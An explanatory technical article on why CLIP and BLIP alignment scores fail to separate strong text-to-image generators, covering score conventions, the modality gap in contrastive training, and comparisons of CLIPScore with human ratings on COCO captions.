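# Why CLIP and BLIP scores no longer separate modern text-to-image models

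## How CLIP and BLIP scores are computed

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Examples include DALL·E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and since 2022 the best generators have come close to the quality of real photographs. Asking people to judge thousands of images is slow and expensive, so most comparisons between generators include an automatic score. Two of the most common scores come from CLIP and BLIP, models that learned from captioned images how well an image and a text match. Each model takes a generated image and its prompt and returns a number, and the generator's score is the average of these numbers over many prompts.

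Strong generators now get nearly the same score, and sometimes a worse generator scores higher. Explaining this requires knowing how the scores are computed, and the names "CLIP score" and "BLIP score" cover several different metrics.

Researchers use CLIP and BLIP scores to measure alignment, or how fully and correctly an image shows what its prompt describes. *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hartwig, Engel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes alignment from general image quality, such as realism, beauty and freedom from visual glitches. Its example prompt asks for an astronaut who floats in the ocean and holds a piña colada with an orange-colored decoration. An aligned image must show the astronaut holding the drink, and the decoration must be orange, not the spacesuit. Giving each property to the right object in this way is called attribute binding. A crude drawing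 could meet all these requirements and so be better aligned than a beautiful photo of an astronaut on the moon.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image or a text. The version of CLIP used in the original CLIPScore produces embeddings of 512 numbers. These numbers define an arrow from a common starting point. In a well-trained model, a picture of a dog and the words "a dog" give arrows that point in similar directions.

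Cosine similarity measures how similar those directions are. It is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings v and c:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

Cosine similarity multiplies the image and text embeddings number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths, so only their directions matter. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give a sum of 12 + 12 = 24 and each have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for embeddings at right angles, and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

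### How CLIP learned to match images and texts

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder that turns a picture into an embedding and a text encoder that turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

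CLIP's developers first tried to make a model predict the exact words of each image's caption, but it learned slowly because many different texts can accompany the same picture. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its text.

In each step of CLIP's contrastive training, the encoders embed a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. The program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives a grid of about a billion values. Only the 32,768 values on the diagonal belong to real pairs. The program multiplies all the cosines by a learned scaling factor, capped at 100. It then treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these texts goes with this image?) and each column as the reverse question, and adjusts both encoders to give the right answers more probability. This moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those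 of mismatched pairs further apart.

Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, and three matter here: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. ViT stands for vision transformer, the type of image encoder. B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the width in pixels of the square patches the encoder cuts an image into. ViT-B/32 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 7 × 7 patches, while ViT-L/14 divides it into 16 × 16. Each version was trained separately and has its own encoders and its own embedding space.

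### CLIPScore, from captions to generated images

The score began in a different field. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted a way to judge captions that software writes for existing images. The usual metrics compared a new caption with several human captions of the same image. Human captions cost money to collect, and a good caption in unusual words scored badly. Hessel and colleagues dropped the human captions. They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the candidate caption, embedded the caption and the image with ViT-B/32, and computed:

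CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore is 2.5 × max(cosine, 0), where the cosine is between the image and text embeddings. The max replaces any negative cosine with zero as a precaution, though the CLIPScore paper reports never observing one. The observed cosines ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches them to roughly 0 to 1, which makes the scores easier to read. This doesn't change any rankings, and a cosine above 0.4 would give a score above 1. The score for a collection is the average over all its image-text pairs.

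CLIPScore worked well for judging captions. Experts graded photo captions from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors), and CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 51.2 with their grades, where 100 is perfect. The best earlier metric reached 50.1 and needed human-written captions for reference.

Another of their tests is more relevant to image generators. Raters had chosen between two captions, and Hessel and colleagues counted how often the preferred caption also got the higher CLIPScore. When people had written both captions, this happened 99.3% of the time if one caption was wrong, but only 56.5% of the time if both were correct, where chance is 50%. Part of the drop is because raters agree less when both captions are correct, and the other metrics did little better (the best got 65.4%). Still, CLIPScore was weak from the start at choosing between correct captions, though it was excellent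 at rejecting wrong ones.

Within months, *Unifying Multimodal Transformer for Bi-directional Image and Text Generation* (October 2021) extended CLIPScore from captioning to image generation. The formula stayed the same, but it now scored different generated images against a fixed prompt instead of different captions against a fixed image. Hessel and colleagues had tested the metric on photographs, clip art, news pictures and images from Twitter, always to judge the text, so their correlations with human judgment don't automatically carry over to generated images.

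Google's researchers used CLIP score as their key automatic measure of alignment in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced the generator Imagen. They noted that CLIP is ineffective at counting and also had people judge the images. *Golden RPG* (2026), which introduces a method for prompts with several objects, still lists CLIP score first among the metrics that researchers at WACV, a computer vision conference, expect to see.

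### Why the same score appears as 0.3, 30 or 0.75

Suppose an image and its prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.30. Depending on who reports it, that result can appear in three forms.

| Convention | Calculation | A cosine of 0.30 appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine, as in *Golden RPG* | cos | 0.30 |
| Hundred-point scale, as in most software | 100 × max(cos, 0) | 30 |
| Original CLIPScore of Hessel and colleagues | 2.5 × max(cos, 0) | 0.75 |

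The hundred-point scale has two origins. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the documentation of a widely used metrics package, replaces the 2.5 in Hessel and colleagues' formula with 100. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) instead multiplies by CLIP's own learned scaling factor, which is capped at 100, and credits the practice to Nichol and colleagues in 2021. Hugging Face's *clip score*, a script on a site where researchers share models and code, keeps the original "A photo depicts" prefix and ViT-B/32 but uses a weight of 1.0, and 2.5 appears only in a comment. Its scores are around 0.3, and a reader who mistook them for original CLIPScores would think the images were terrible.

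Dividing a score by its multiplier recovers the cosine, but no formula converts a ViT-B/32 cosine into a ViT-L/14 cosine. The two versions have different encoders, so the angle between the same image and prompt differs in each. Hessel and colleagues warned that their multiplier of 2.5 applied only to ViT-B/32 and that larger versions might spread their cosines differently. Tools also use different versions. Lightning AI's package defaults to ViT-L/14 and offers seven choices, PyPI's *CLIP Score for PyTorch* now defaults to ViT-B/32, and Hugging Face's tutorial *Evaluating Diffusion Models* uses ViT-B/16. So scores of 31 in one publication and 32 in another don't show which generator is better unless both used the same CLIP version, prompts and prefix.

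Even a careful comparison has some noise. The Hugging Face tutorial scores Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 35.7 on six prompts, then at 34.9 when it repeats the test with a fixed random seed. Version 1.5 scores 36.2, which the tutorial takes as a sign of improvement, though it warns that six prompts are far too few. Version 1.5 scored 1.3 higher than the second run of version 1.4, but the two runs of version 1.4 differed by 0.8.

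Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, criticize CLIPScore for giving a single value with no indication of confidence. They propose hiding random parts of the image and caption, recomputing the score many times and looking at the spread.

### The different numbers that go by the name of BLIP

Li, Li and colleagues at the software company Salesforce trained BLIP on three tasks at once (*BLIP*, 2022). People have since made a score from the component trained on each task.

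The contrastive component, ITC (image-text contrastive), works like CLIP. It embeds the image and the text separately, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

BLIP's image-text matching (ITM) component processes the image and text together. Its text encoder has extra cross-attention layers, which feed information from the image into the text representation as the encoder builds it. A small final layer then outputs the ITM score, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the image and text match. Li and colleagues trained the component on difficult mismatches by more often choosing wrong captions that the contrastive component had rated as similar to the image.

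A demonstration on Replicate, a service that runs models on request, gives BLIP's matching probability and cosine similarity for a photo of a woman and a dog on a beach. With a correct caption, the probability is 0.9977 and the cosine is 0.5177. With a caption about a dog and a cat playing in a garden, the probability is 0.0000 and the cosine is 0.2619. One example is little evidence of accuracy, but it shows how differently the two outputs are scaled. In the model's official release, Hugging Face's *blip-itm-base-coco*, a single setting switches between them, so a "BLIP score of 0.5" could be a very good cosine or an undecided probability.

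BLIP's remaining component generates captions, which can be used to score an image indirectly. *LLMScore* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. BLIP-2, the successor model, captions the generated image, and a text metric then compares that caption with the prompt. The metric may count matching words or take the cosine between the two texts' CLIP embeddings. The comparison misses anything the caption leaves out, and BLIP's captions are short. For the beach photo, BLIP produced "a woman sitting on the beach with a dog". Two texts also usually get a much higher cosine than a text and an image do. Lightning AI's documentation gives 91.4, on the hundred-point scale, for two differently worded sentences about the same news story.

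BLIP-VQA, the visual question answering form of BLIP, takes an image and a question and returns an answer. For the beach photo, "where is the woman?" gives "on beach". People build metrics on it by turning the prompt into questions. Hartwig and colleagues describe a variant that asks about one object and its attributes at a time, because the model tends to mix up which attribute belongs to which object when a question covers several. These metrics don't use similarity between embeddings, and their results are not evidence for or against BLIP's ITC and ITM scores.

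### Four ways a score can fail to separate generators

Real photographs with correct captions get some average score, and above that average a higher score no longer means better alignment. Once generators reach that average, the score can't show whether their alignment has improved further.

A metric can also have a compressed range, meaning that nearly all scores fall within a narrow band whatever the image quality. In Lightning AI's documentation, a picture made of random colored pixels gets 24.4 for the prompt "a photo of a cat". The Stable Diffusion images in the Hugging Face tutorial, scored with the same CLIP version and scale, average around 35. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but about 11 points out of 100 separate pure static from recognizable pictures. Multiplying the scores doesn't help, because the noise grows along with the differences. Averaging over more images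 does help, and can reveal a small but real gap. If single scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, an average over 100 images is uncertain by about 0.3 and an average over 10,000 by about 0.03. A metric is saturated when better generators no longer reliably get higher scores, because of a ceiling, a compressed range or both.

A different problem, which more images won't fix, is that the score barely changes when an image gets some particular thing wrong. The Imagen researchers gave counting as an example. Lu and colleagues show another with two images for the prompt "A red book and a yellow vase". One is correct, and the other has no red book and a vase of the wrong color. Human raters gave the correct image full marks and the other about half, but the two images had similar CLIP and BLIP scores. The weakness is limited to certain errors, though. In 2017, Shekhar and colleagues built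 a dataset called FOIL by swapping one noun in correct captions for a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". Hessel and colleagues ran CLIPScore on a sample of it, and the correct caption got the higher score 87.2% of the time.

The worst failure is a wrong order, in which the generator that people judge to be worse gets the higher score. The other three failures tend to produce near-ties, which look inconclusive, but a wrong order looks like a real result, and scoring more images makes it look more certain.

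The main alternatives to similarity scores are human ratings, question-based metrics and preference models. In the human evaluation of Imagen, raters saw an image with its prompt and answered whether the prompt accurately described the image, with about 51 ratings per image. Question-based metrics, such as TIFA, DSG and VQAScore, are computed from a vision-language model's answers to questions about the image. Preference models, such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward, are trained on people's choices between images, so their scores reflect what people like as well as whether the image fits the prompt.

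## Why matching images and captions score only about 0.3

Cosine similarity can reach 1, but CLIP usually gives a photograph and its correct caption only about 0.3. CLIP's training depends only on differences between cosines, so an absolute value such as 0.3 has no fixed meaning. CLIP also places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, which keeps even a very good match far below 1.

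### Training depends only on differences between cosines

Let a(i, j) be the cosine between image i and text j in CLIP's training grid, so that a(i, i) belongs to a real pair. Training tries to minimize a number called the loss, which for image i is:

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s × a(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s × a(i, j)) ]

Here exp(x) is e to the power x, s is the learned scaling factor, and the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. Radford and colleagues compute the same loss for each text against all the images and average the two.

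Researchers usually write the scaling factor s as 1/τ and call τ the temperature. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, which makes s about 14, and needed the cap of 100 to keep training stable. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the final temperature as 1/100, so s ended at its cap.

If every cosine in the grid rises by the same amount c, the top of the fraction and every term in the sum below it grow by a factor of exp(s × c). The factor cancels, so the loss doesn't change. Geometry limits which grids of cosines are possible, but the loss is no lower with matching pairs at 0.9 than at 0.3 if the mismatches are also higher by the same amount.

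A small difference in cosine is enough for a low loss. In an idealized batch of 32,768 pairs, every matching pair has a cosine of 0.30 and every mismatched pair has 0.15. Multiplying the difference by 100 gives 15, and e to the power 15 is about 3.3 million, so the right text has about 3.3 million times the weight of each wrong text. All 32,767 wrong texts together have about a hundredth of the right text's weight. The model therefore gives the right text a probability of 99%, and the loss is about 0.01, compared with 10.4 for random guessing.

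| Matching pairs | Mismatches | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0100 |
| 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.0037 |
| 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.0014 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.0100 |

Once the loss is small, each further 0.01 of cosine divides it by about 2.7. At a loss of 0.01, going from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the loss by only 0.006, whereas training has already lowered it by more than 10, so there is little pressure left to spread the scores out. At the starting temperature of 0.07, reaching the same loss of 0.01 would need a difference of about 1.05 between matching and mismatched pairs, with matching pairs near 1 and mismatches slightly below 0. The large scaling factor lets CLIP reach a low loss with scores in a narrow range.

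In real batches, some wrong captions nearly fit the image. If one wrong caption in the example scores 0.28 and the rest stay at 0.15, the loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.14, and almost all of it comes from that one caption. Low temperatures therefore concentrate training on wrong captions that score above or just below the right one, and training does little to lower the many that already score far below it. *TeMo* (2026), which proposes a way to vary the temperature during training, reviews earlier research on this effect.

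Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, derive a further reason for the narrow band. When the temperature τ is very low, the loss for an image is roughly the highest cosine in its row minus the cosine of the right text, divided by τ. This is zero when the right text has the highest cosine and otherwise grows with the difference. An encoder that can't avoid some mistakes can reduce the loss from them by moving all the cosines closer to their average, which shrinks the differences without changing the order.

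### Images and texts occupy separate regions

Liang and colleagues found that many contrastive models place image embeddings in one region and text embeddings in another. They called this pattern the modality gap, where a modality is a type of data such as images or text. When they embedded 5,000 images and captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, the average image embedding was 0.82 from the average text embedding. Embeddings are normalized to length 1, so two of them can be at most 2 apart.

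That distance of 0.82 implies a low average cosine between images and captions. Liang and colleagues also found that the average cosine was 0.47 between two images in CLIP's vision transformer and 0.51 between two texts in its text encoder. If those figures describe the same embeddings as the 0.82, the average cosine between an image and a randomly chosen caption is (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2, or about 0.15. Matching captions score only about 0.3, so a typical image is more similar to an unrelated image than to its own caption. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) also reports higher similarities within a modality than across modalities for ViT-B/32.

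A toy calculation shows how placing image and text embeddings in separate regions can limit the cosine of even a perfect match. Suppose each embedding has length 1, with 70% of its squared length in directions that only its own modality uses and 30% in directions that both share. The image-only and text-only parts are at right angles, so they add nothing to the cosine. The shared parts each have length √0.3, so the highest possible score is √0.3 × √0.3 = 0.30, reached when they point in exactly the same direction. If the shared parts of a mismatched pair have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the pair scores 0.15. The 70% figure was chosen to reproduce the observed scores, not measured.

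There is evidence that the embeddings divide roughly in this way. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) compared the average value of each embedding dimension for images and for texts. Most averages were close, a few differed greatly, and two dimensions were enough to tell every image from every text. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions that need not line up with single dimensions. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, trained with a mild preference for directions that images and texts use equally. Most of the directions it found were shared, but a handful of strong ones belonged only to images or only to texts and acted as a fixed label for the modality.

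When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed the single-modality directions, the gap nearly closed and the embeddings mostly kept their ability to match images with captions. Recall, which measures how often a search finds the right match, changed by about 0.02 or less in five of the six models they tested. It changed by 0.125 in the sixth, ViT-B/32, which the original CLIPScore used. The clean division in the toy calculation is therefore only approximate for at least that model.

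### Why the gap exists

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liang and colleagues first examined the encoders before training. A deep network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for all inputs, so its embeddings fill only a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99, and the effect persisted with random noise as input. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so their embeddings start in different cones.

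Small CLIP models trained from scratch on MS COCO at a temperature of 1/100 show how much the starting point matters. With ordinary random weights, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. When the text embeddings were rotated onto the image embeddings before training, the distance still grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Starting with images and text in separate cones makes the final gap larger, but training creates a gap even without them.

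Liang and colleagues also moved the image and text embeddings of the released CLIP toward each other and recomputed the loss. At a temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82, but at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered it. Adding a constant to every cosine would leave the loss unchanged, but moving the embeddings and then restoring their length to 1 also changes the differences between cosines. In a simulation with six pairs, the loss no longer rose as the gap closed once they removed two pairs whose nearest partners were wrong.

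#### The contrastive loss

In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the difference between images and texts by replacing CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and training on pairs of identical images. They made the two sets of embeddings overlap at the start. After training to zero loss on 2,048 images, a linear classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding. They concluded that the loss itself creates the gap and proposed calling it the contrastive gap. But the squared distance between the two sets' averages was only 0.06, against about 0.67 in the released CLIP, so this result alone can't explain scores of 0.3.

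Mager and colleagues got a much larger gap from a similar design. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit, with random rotation, cropping and noise. The two encoders' averages ended 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.07 apart at 0.09. At low temperatures, matching pairs had cosines far below 1 and mismatches had cosines far above 0. At high temperatures, matching pairs were close to 1 and mismatches averaged about 0. Both encoders received the same kind of data, and only the temperature varied between these runs.

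Raising the temperature can also make CLIP less accurate, though. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO and raised the temperature from 0.01 to 0.70, the gap almost vanished, but the share of images for which the right caption ranked first fell from 75.8% to 49.7%. Accuracy at recognizing the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, fell from 51.9% to 15.5%.

#### Captions that leave things out

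Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to an information imbalance in the data. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder has no information about which details the caption's writer picked. Part of what it encodes therefore has no counterpart in the text, which limits how close together it can bring matching pairs. Near that limit, the remaining way to lower the loss is to push mismatched pairs further apart. The loss pushes images away from texts but never pushes two images or two texts apart, so the image embeddings as a group move away from the text embeddings.

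The researchers tested this on images of digits with varying color, size and thickness. They kept the images the same and varied how many of these properties the captions named along with the digit. The more properties the captions named, the smaller the gap. When the captions were complete, training closed even a gap that was large at the start, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the starting cones are the main cause. The researchers also trained three CLIP models on real web images, one with full captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter. The model trained on full captions had the smallest gap.

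Information imbalance also explains why the image encoder emphasizes objects. Captions nearly always name the main object but only sometimes its color or material, so focusing on the object is the best way for the encoder to predict a caption's content. Schrodi and colleagues found this object bias in most of the 98 models they examined. Overall word frequency doesn't explain it, because attribute words were more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a very large web dataset. When the researchers made another property, such as color, the one that every caption named, the trained model emphasized that property instead. A bias toward objects would help explain why a similarity score changes little when a property ends up on the wrong object. But models with less object bias were not clearly better at recognizing attributes, so the link is unproven.

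The gap may also help a model represent uncertainty. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the quarter-length captions, which make the right match less certain, once with a fixed temperature and once with an adjustable one. Both versions ended about equally uncertain in their predictions, but the one with the fixed temperature reached that uncertainty by widening its gap more. The temperature is the same for all pairs, while changes to the embeddings can lower confidence for some pairs and not others.

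#### Where the theories agree

Yi and colleagues proved that the loss is lowest when there is no gap between image and text embeddings, even if the embeddings have to stay within cones. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which the embeddings of each modality fill fewer dimensions than the space has. If images and texts collapse onto different subspaces, the gap becomes the smallest angle between them.

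Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show that a gap can form without such a collapse. They followed training step by step, starting from two tight, separate clusters, each spread equally in every dimension. Early training flattens each cluster along the line between them. Later steps align the matching pairs in all the other directions but barely change the distance along that line. The loss ends up close to zero because each item's true partner is already its nearest neighbor in the other modality.

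These two results conflict less than they seem to, because Yi and colleagues describe where the loss is lowest, while Chowers and colleagues describe where training tends to stop. Chowers and colleagues also connect the gap to the cancelling constant. If the gap is perpendicular to all the variation within images and within texts, it adds the same amount to the cosine of every pair, matching or not. The loss is then the same with or without the gap, so lowering the loss does not require closing it.

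It now seems settled that contrastive models with separate encoders generally develop the gap, that low temperatures sustain it, and that it can appear with only one kind of data. The starting cones affect its size but aren't necessary for it. Most of the experiments fit the idea that a low temperature produces a large gap when the encoders can't match every pair with confidence. Fahim and colleagues used identical images, which left no such uncertainty, and found a small gap. Mager and colleagues used altered digits, which did create uncertainty, and found a large one. In data from the web, incomplete captions are an obvious source of uncertainty. Nobody has yet shown how much of CLIP's gap of 0.82 comes from each cause.

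It's also unclear how much harm the gap does. Across Schrodi and colleagues' 98 models, those with a larger gap performed slightly better, but this was because they tended to be larger models. After controlling for model size, a larger gap went with worse performance. Chowers and colleagues found that the gap makes a model's choices less stable. Small disturbances can easily reorder scores that lie in a narrow band. Rewording a caption without changing its meaning can make CLIP label the same picture a frog instead of a dog, and models can lose more than 6% of their accuracy.

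### The same problem in BLIP, and a different one

BLIP's contrastive component (ITC) also learned by ranking the right text above the wrong ones, so a constant added to all its cosines cancels out, as it does for CLIP. Its cosines therefore have no fixed meaning either. BLIP gave the correct caption of the beach photo 0.52, well above CLIP's typical 0.3, because the two models' scores settled at different levels in training, not because BLIP is more certain or accurate.

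The matching component (ITM) is a yes/no classifier that outputs a probability p that an image and caption match. The usual loss is −log p for a real pair and −log(1 − p) for a mismatch. The level of the outputs matters with this loss, because raising them all by the same amount would increase the loss for mismatches.

But this training pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1, so they should cluster near those limits. A matching pair at 0.99 still has a loss of 0.01, which falls to 0.001 at 0.999. The beach photo's two matching probabilities, close to 1 and 0, fit this pattern, though the difficult mismatches in BLIP's training should produce some intermediate values.

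If most ITM scores lie near 0 or 1, their average is close to a pass rate. A generator with 97 images at 0.998 and 3 at 0 would average 0.968. Two generators that both pass nearly every prompt would score about the same, even if one follows the details of the prompts much better.

### Why stretching the numbers doesn't help

Multiplying scores by 2.5 increases the noise as much as the differences, and squaring them has nearly the same effect. Suppose two generators have average cosines of 0.310 and 0.300, each uncertain by 0.005. Squaring the averages gives 0.0961 and 0.0900, each uncertain by about 0.003. The difference is about twice the uncertainty both before and after squaring, and the same generator is ahead.

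*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) compares eight image generators and squares their CLIP scores to stretch what it calls a "compressed" range. Each generator produced 50,000 images of ImageNet's object classes, and the benchmark scored every image against the words "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Scores on the hundred-point scale ran from 20.4 to 32.1. The lowest came from a model that normally needs many steps but was limited to one, and its images showed almost nothing recognizable. When the generators took 25 steps, all the scores fell between 29.9 and 32.1. Squaring turns the 7% difference between those two values into a 15% difference but doesn't change how the generators rank.

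Squaring also leaves questionable results in place. At 25 steps and the same settings, the small model MeanFlow scored 31.5 and FLUX.1, a leading text-to-image system, scored 30.4. The benchmark's sample images show visible artifacts from the one-step models, including MeanFlow, and coherent pictures from FLUX.1. MeanFlow's higher score may still be right about alignment, because the benchmark's protocol puts FLUX.1 at a disadvantage and CLIP score isn't meant to detect artifacts. If the order is wrong, squaring can't correct it.

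The benchmark's combined metric divides FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, by the square of the CLIP score, and a lower result is better. This changes some rankings. By FID alone, Scale-RAE at 25 steps beats another model, SiT, 21.9 to 22.4, but SiT's higher CLIP score puts it ahead on the combined metric, 228 to 243. The combined metric adds information to FID because it includes CLIP score. The exponent, which the researchers chose, only sets how much weight CLIP score gets.

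Squaring each image's score before averaging is riskier because it can reverse the ranking of two generators. A generator whose two images score 0.20 and 0.40 averages 0.30, below one whose two images both score 0.31. After squaring, the averages are 0.100 and 0.096, so the first generator ranks higher.

Closing the modality gap, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, is a more elaborate way to raise the scores. Schrodi and colleagues made simple shifts to the embeddings, which raised the average similarity but didn't improve performance. Mager and colleagues changed the training so that images also had to stand apart from other images, and texts from other texts. Fine-tuning with a small share of these comparisons left a gap of 0.12, against 0.88 with the ordinary loss, but the right caption ranked first for 75.82% of images, against 75.83% before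 the change.

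## Real photographs and Stable Diffusion on COCO captions

By 2022, researchers usually tested a new text-to-image model on captions from MS COCO. Each caption describes a real photograph, so researchers can score the photograph too and see whether a generated image does as well. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with both CLIPScore and human raters in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, and concluded that CLIPScore was saturated.

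They also reviewed 37 publications on text-to-image generation and found that 17 relied on automatic metrics alone. Of the other 20, only four reported how many ratings each image received, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

### Human ratings against CLIPScore

Otani and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to grade images shown with their captions. The raters scored each image from 1 to 5 for alignment with the caption and for fidelity (how much it looks like a real photograph). In a pilot, raters given generic labels barely agreed on alignment, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More specific questions and labels, such as "Has a few minor discrepancies", raised alpha to 0.26. The instructions recommended that label for an image whose caption placed a cat on top of a keyboard when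 the cat was not there.

The main test used 1,000 COCO captions. For each caption, three raters judged the real photograph and one image from each of four generators, for a total of 15,000 ratings. Agreement on alignment was still only moderate, at 0.48. The researchers also tested smaller samples of the captions and found that a consistent ranking required more than 100, so 1,000 was more than enough.

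Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the strongest of the four generators. LAFITE is a GAN, a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. CogView2 is a transformer trained on Chinese and English captions. GLIDE, from OpenAI, is a diffusion model like Stable Diffusion, but the test used the small public version. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a full model with 3.5 billion parameters and a released one that has 300 million and was trained without images of people. Many COCO captions describe people, so GLIDE's poor result here is weak evidence about the full model.

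| Images | CLIPScore | Human alignment (1–5) | Human fidelity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 0.82 | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.78 | 4.35 | 3.09 |
| Real photographs | 0.76 | 4.78 | 4.49 |
| GLIDE (small version) | 0.68 | 2.96 | 2.56 |
| CogView2 | 0.68 | 3.55 | 2.19 |

Raters ranked the photographs first for alignment and Stable Diffusion second, but CLIPScore ranked LAFITE first and the photographs third. FID, the other automatic metric in the test, ranked CogView2 best of the four generators, though raters ranked it third for fidelity.

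Otani and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between even a photograph and its own caption. On the original CLIPScore scale, the photographs' 0.76 means a cosine of about 0.30, which is far below 1, largely because of the modality gap. An image can therefore get some of the caption wrong and still be as close to the caption as the photograph is. Stable Diffusion's images were already within that margin, so Otani and colleagues called CLIPScore "already saturated" and doubted that it could still evaluate the best generators. Raters still scored the photographs 0.43 points higher, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while CLIPScore favored the generated images by only 0.02, or 0.008 in cosine.

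### What the score still separated

The five sets of images in the table form ten pairs. CLIPScore orders six pairs the same way as the alignment ratings and three the opposite way. It ties the remaining pair, GLIDE and CogView2, which raters placed 0.59 points apart. The three reversed pairs are all among the photographs, Stable Diffusion and LAFITE. Without LAFITE, the only reversal is between Stable Diffusion and the photographs.

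CLIPScore was still useful in this test. It ranked Stable Diffusion 0.10 above both GLIDE and CogView2, and raters also scored it higher by wide margins (1.39 and 0.80 points). It failed mostly at the top of the ranking, where the remaining errors are small.

The test is weaker evidence about comparisons between two strong generators, which developers usually want to make. It included only one strong generator, and a generator that outscores photographs could in principle still score lower than a better generator. Later tests of this used SDXL and DALL·E 3.

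A test from December 2022 gave a more favorable result. Galatolo, Cimino and Cogotti (2022), in *TeTIm-Eval*, wrote captions for 300 images in ten categories, from Renaissance paintings to food photos, and used five generators to illustrate them. They showed 183 people a caption with the real image and a generated one and asked which was real. Fewer correct answers meant that the generator was more convincing.

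| Generator | Correct answers | CLIP score (hundred-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 62% | 29 |
| DALL·E 2 | 63% | 29 |
| Craiyon | 71% | 28 |
| Latent Diffusion | 71% | 26 |
| GLIDE | 73% | 22 |

CLIP score and human judgments give the same order, and the tie at the top in CLIP score matches a near-tie in the human judgments. But people were asked about realism, and CLIP score is supposed to measure alignment, so the agreement may only mean that the better generators of 2022 were better at both. It does show that CLIP score could still rank generators that differed greatly in quality.

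### Why generated images can outscore photographs

#### Training against the metric

LAFITE had the highest score and the lowest fidelity rating, probably because of how it was trained. *LAFITE* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained the generator with a loss computed using CLIP. This loss is almost the same as the one that trained CLIP to pick the right image for each text, except that CLIP stays fixed and the generator changes. The generator lowers the loss by producing images whose CLIP embeddings have a higher cosine similarity to those of their own texts, which is what CLIPScore measures. By default, LAFITE used ViT-B/32, the same version of CLIP as the original CLIPScore.

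LAFITE used a higher temperature than CLIP, so its generator can keep lowering its loss by raising the cosine similarity of matching pairs. CLIP's training ended at a temperature of 0.01, where a cosine difference of 0.15 between matching and mismatched pairs brings the loss near zero. At LAFITE's temperature of 0.5, the same difference gives the right image only about 1.35 times the weight of each wrong one.

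Some of the improvement was real, because training against CLIP put more of the right objects in the images. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version on COCO that used CLIP's text encoder but left out this loss. Semantic object accuracy, which uses an object detector to check whether the things a caption names appear in the image, was 47.7 without the loss and 59.5 with it. But CLIPScore exaggerated the benefit, since raters put LAFITE's alignment well below Stable Diffusion's.

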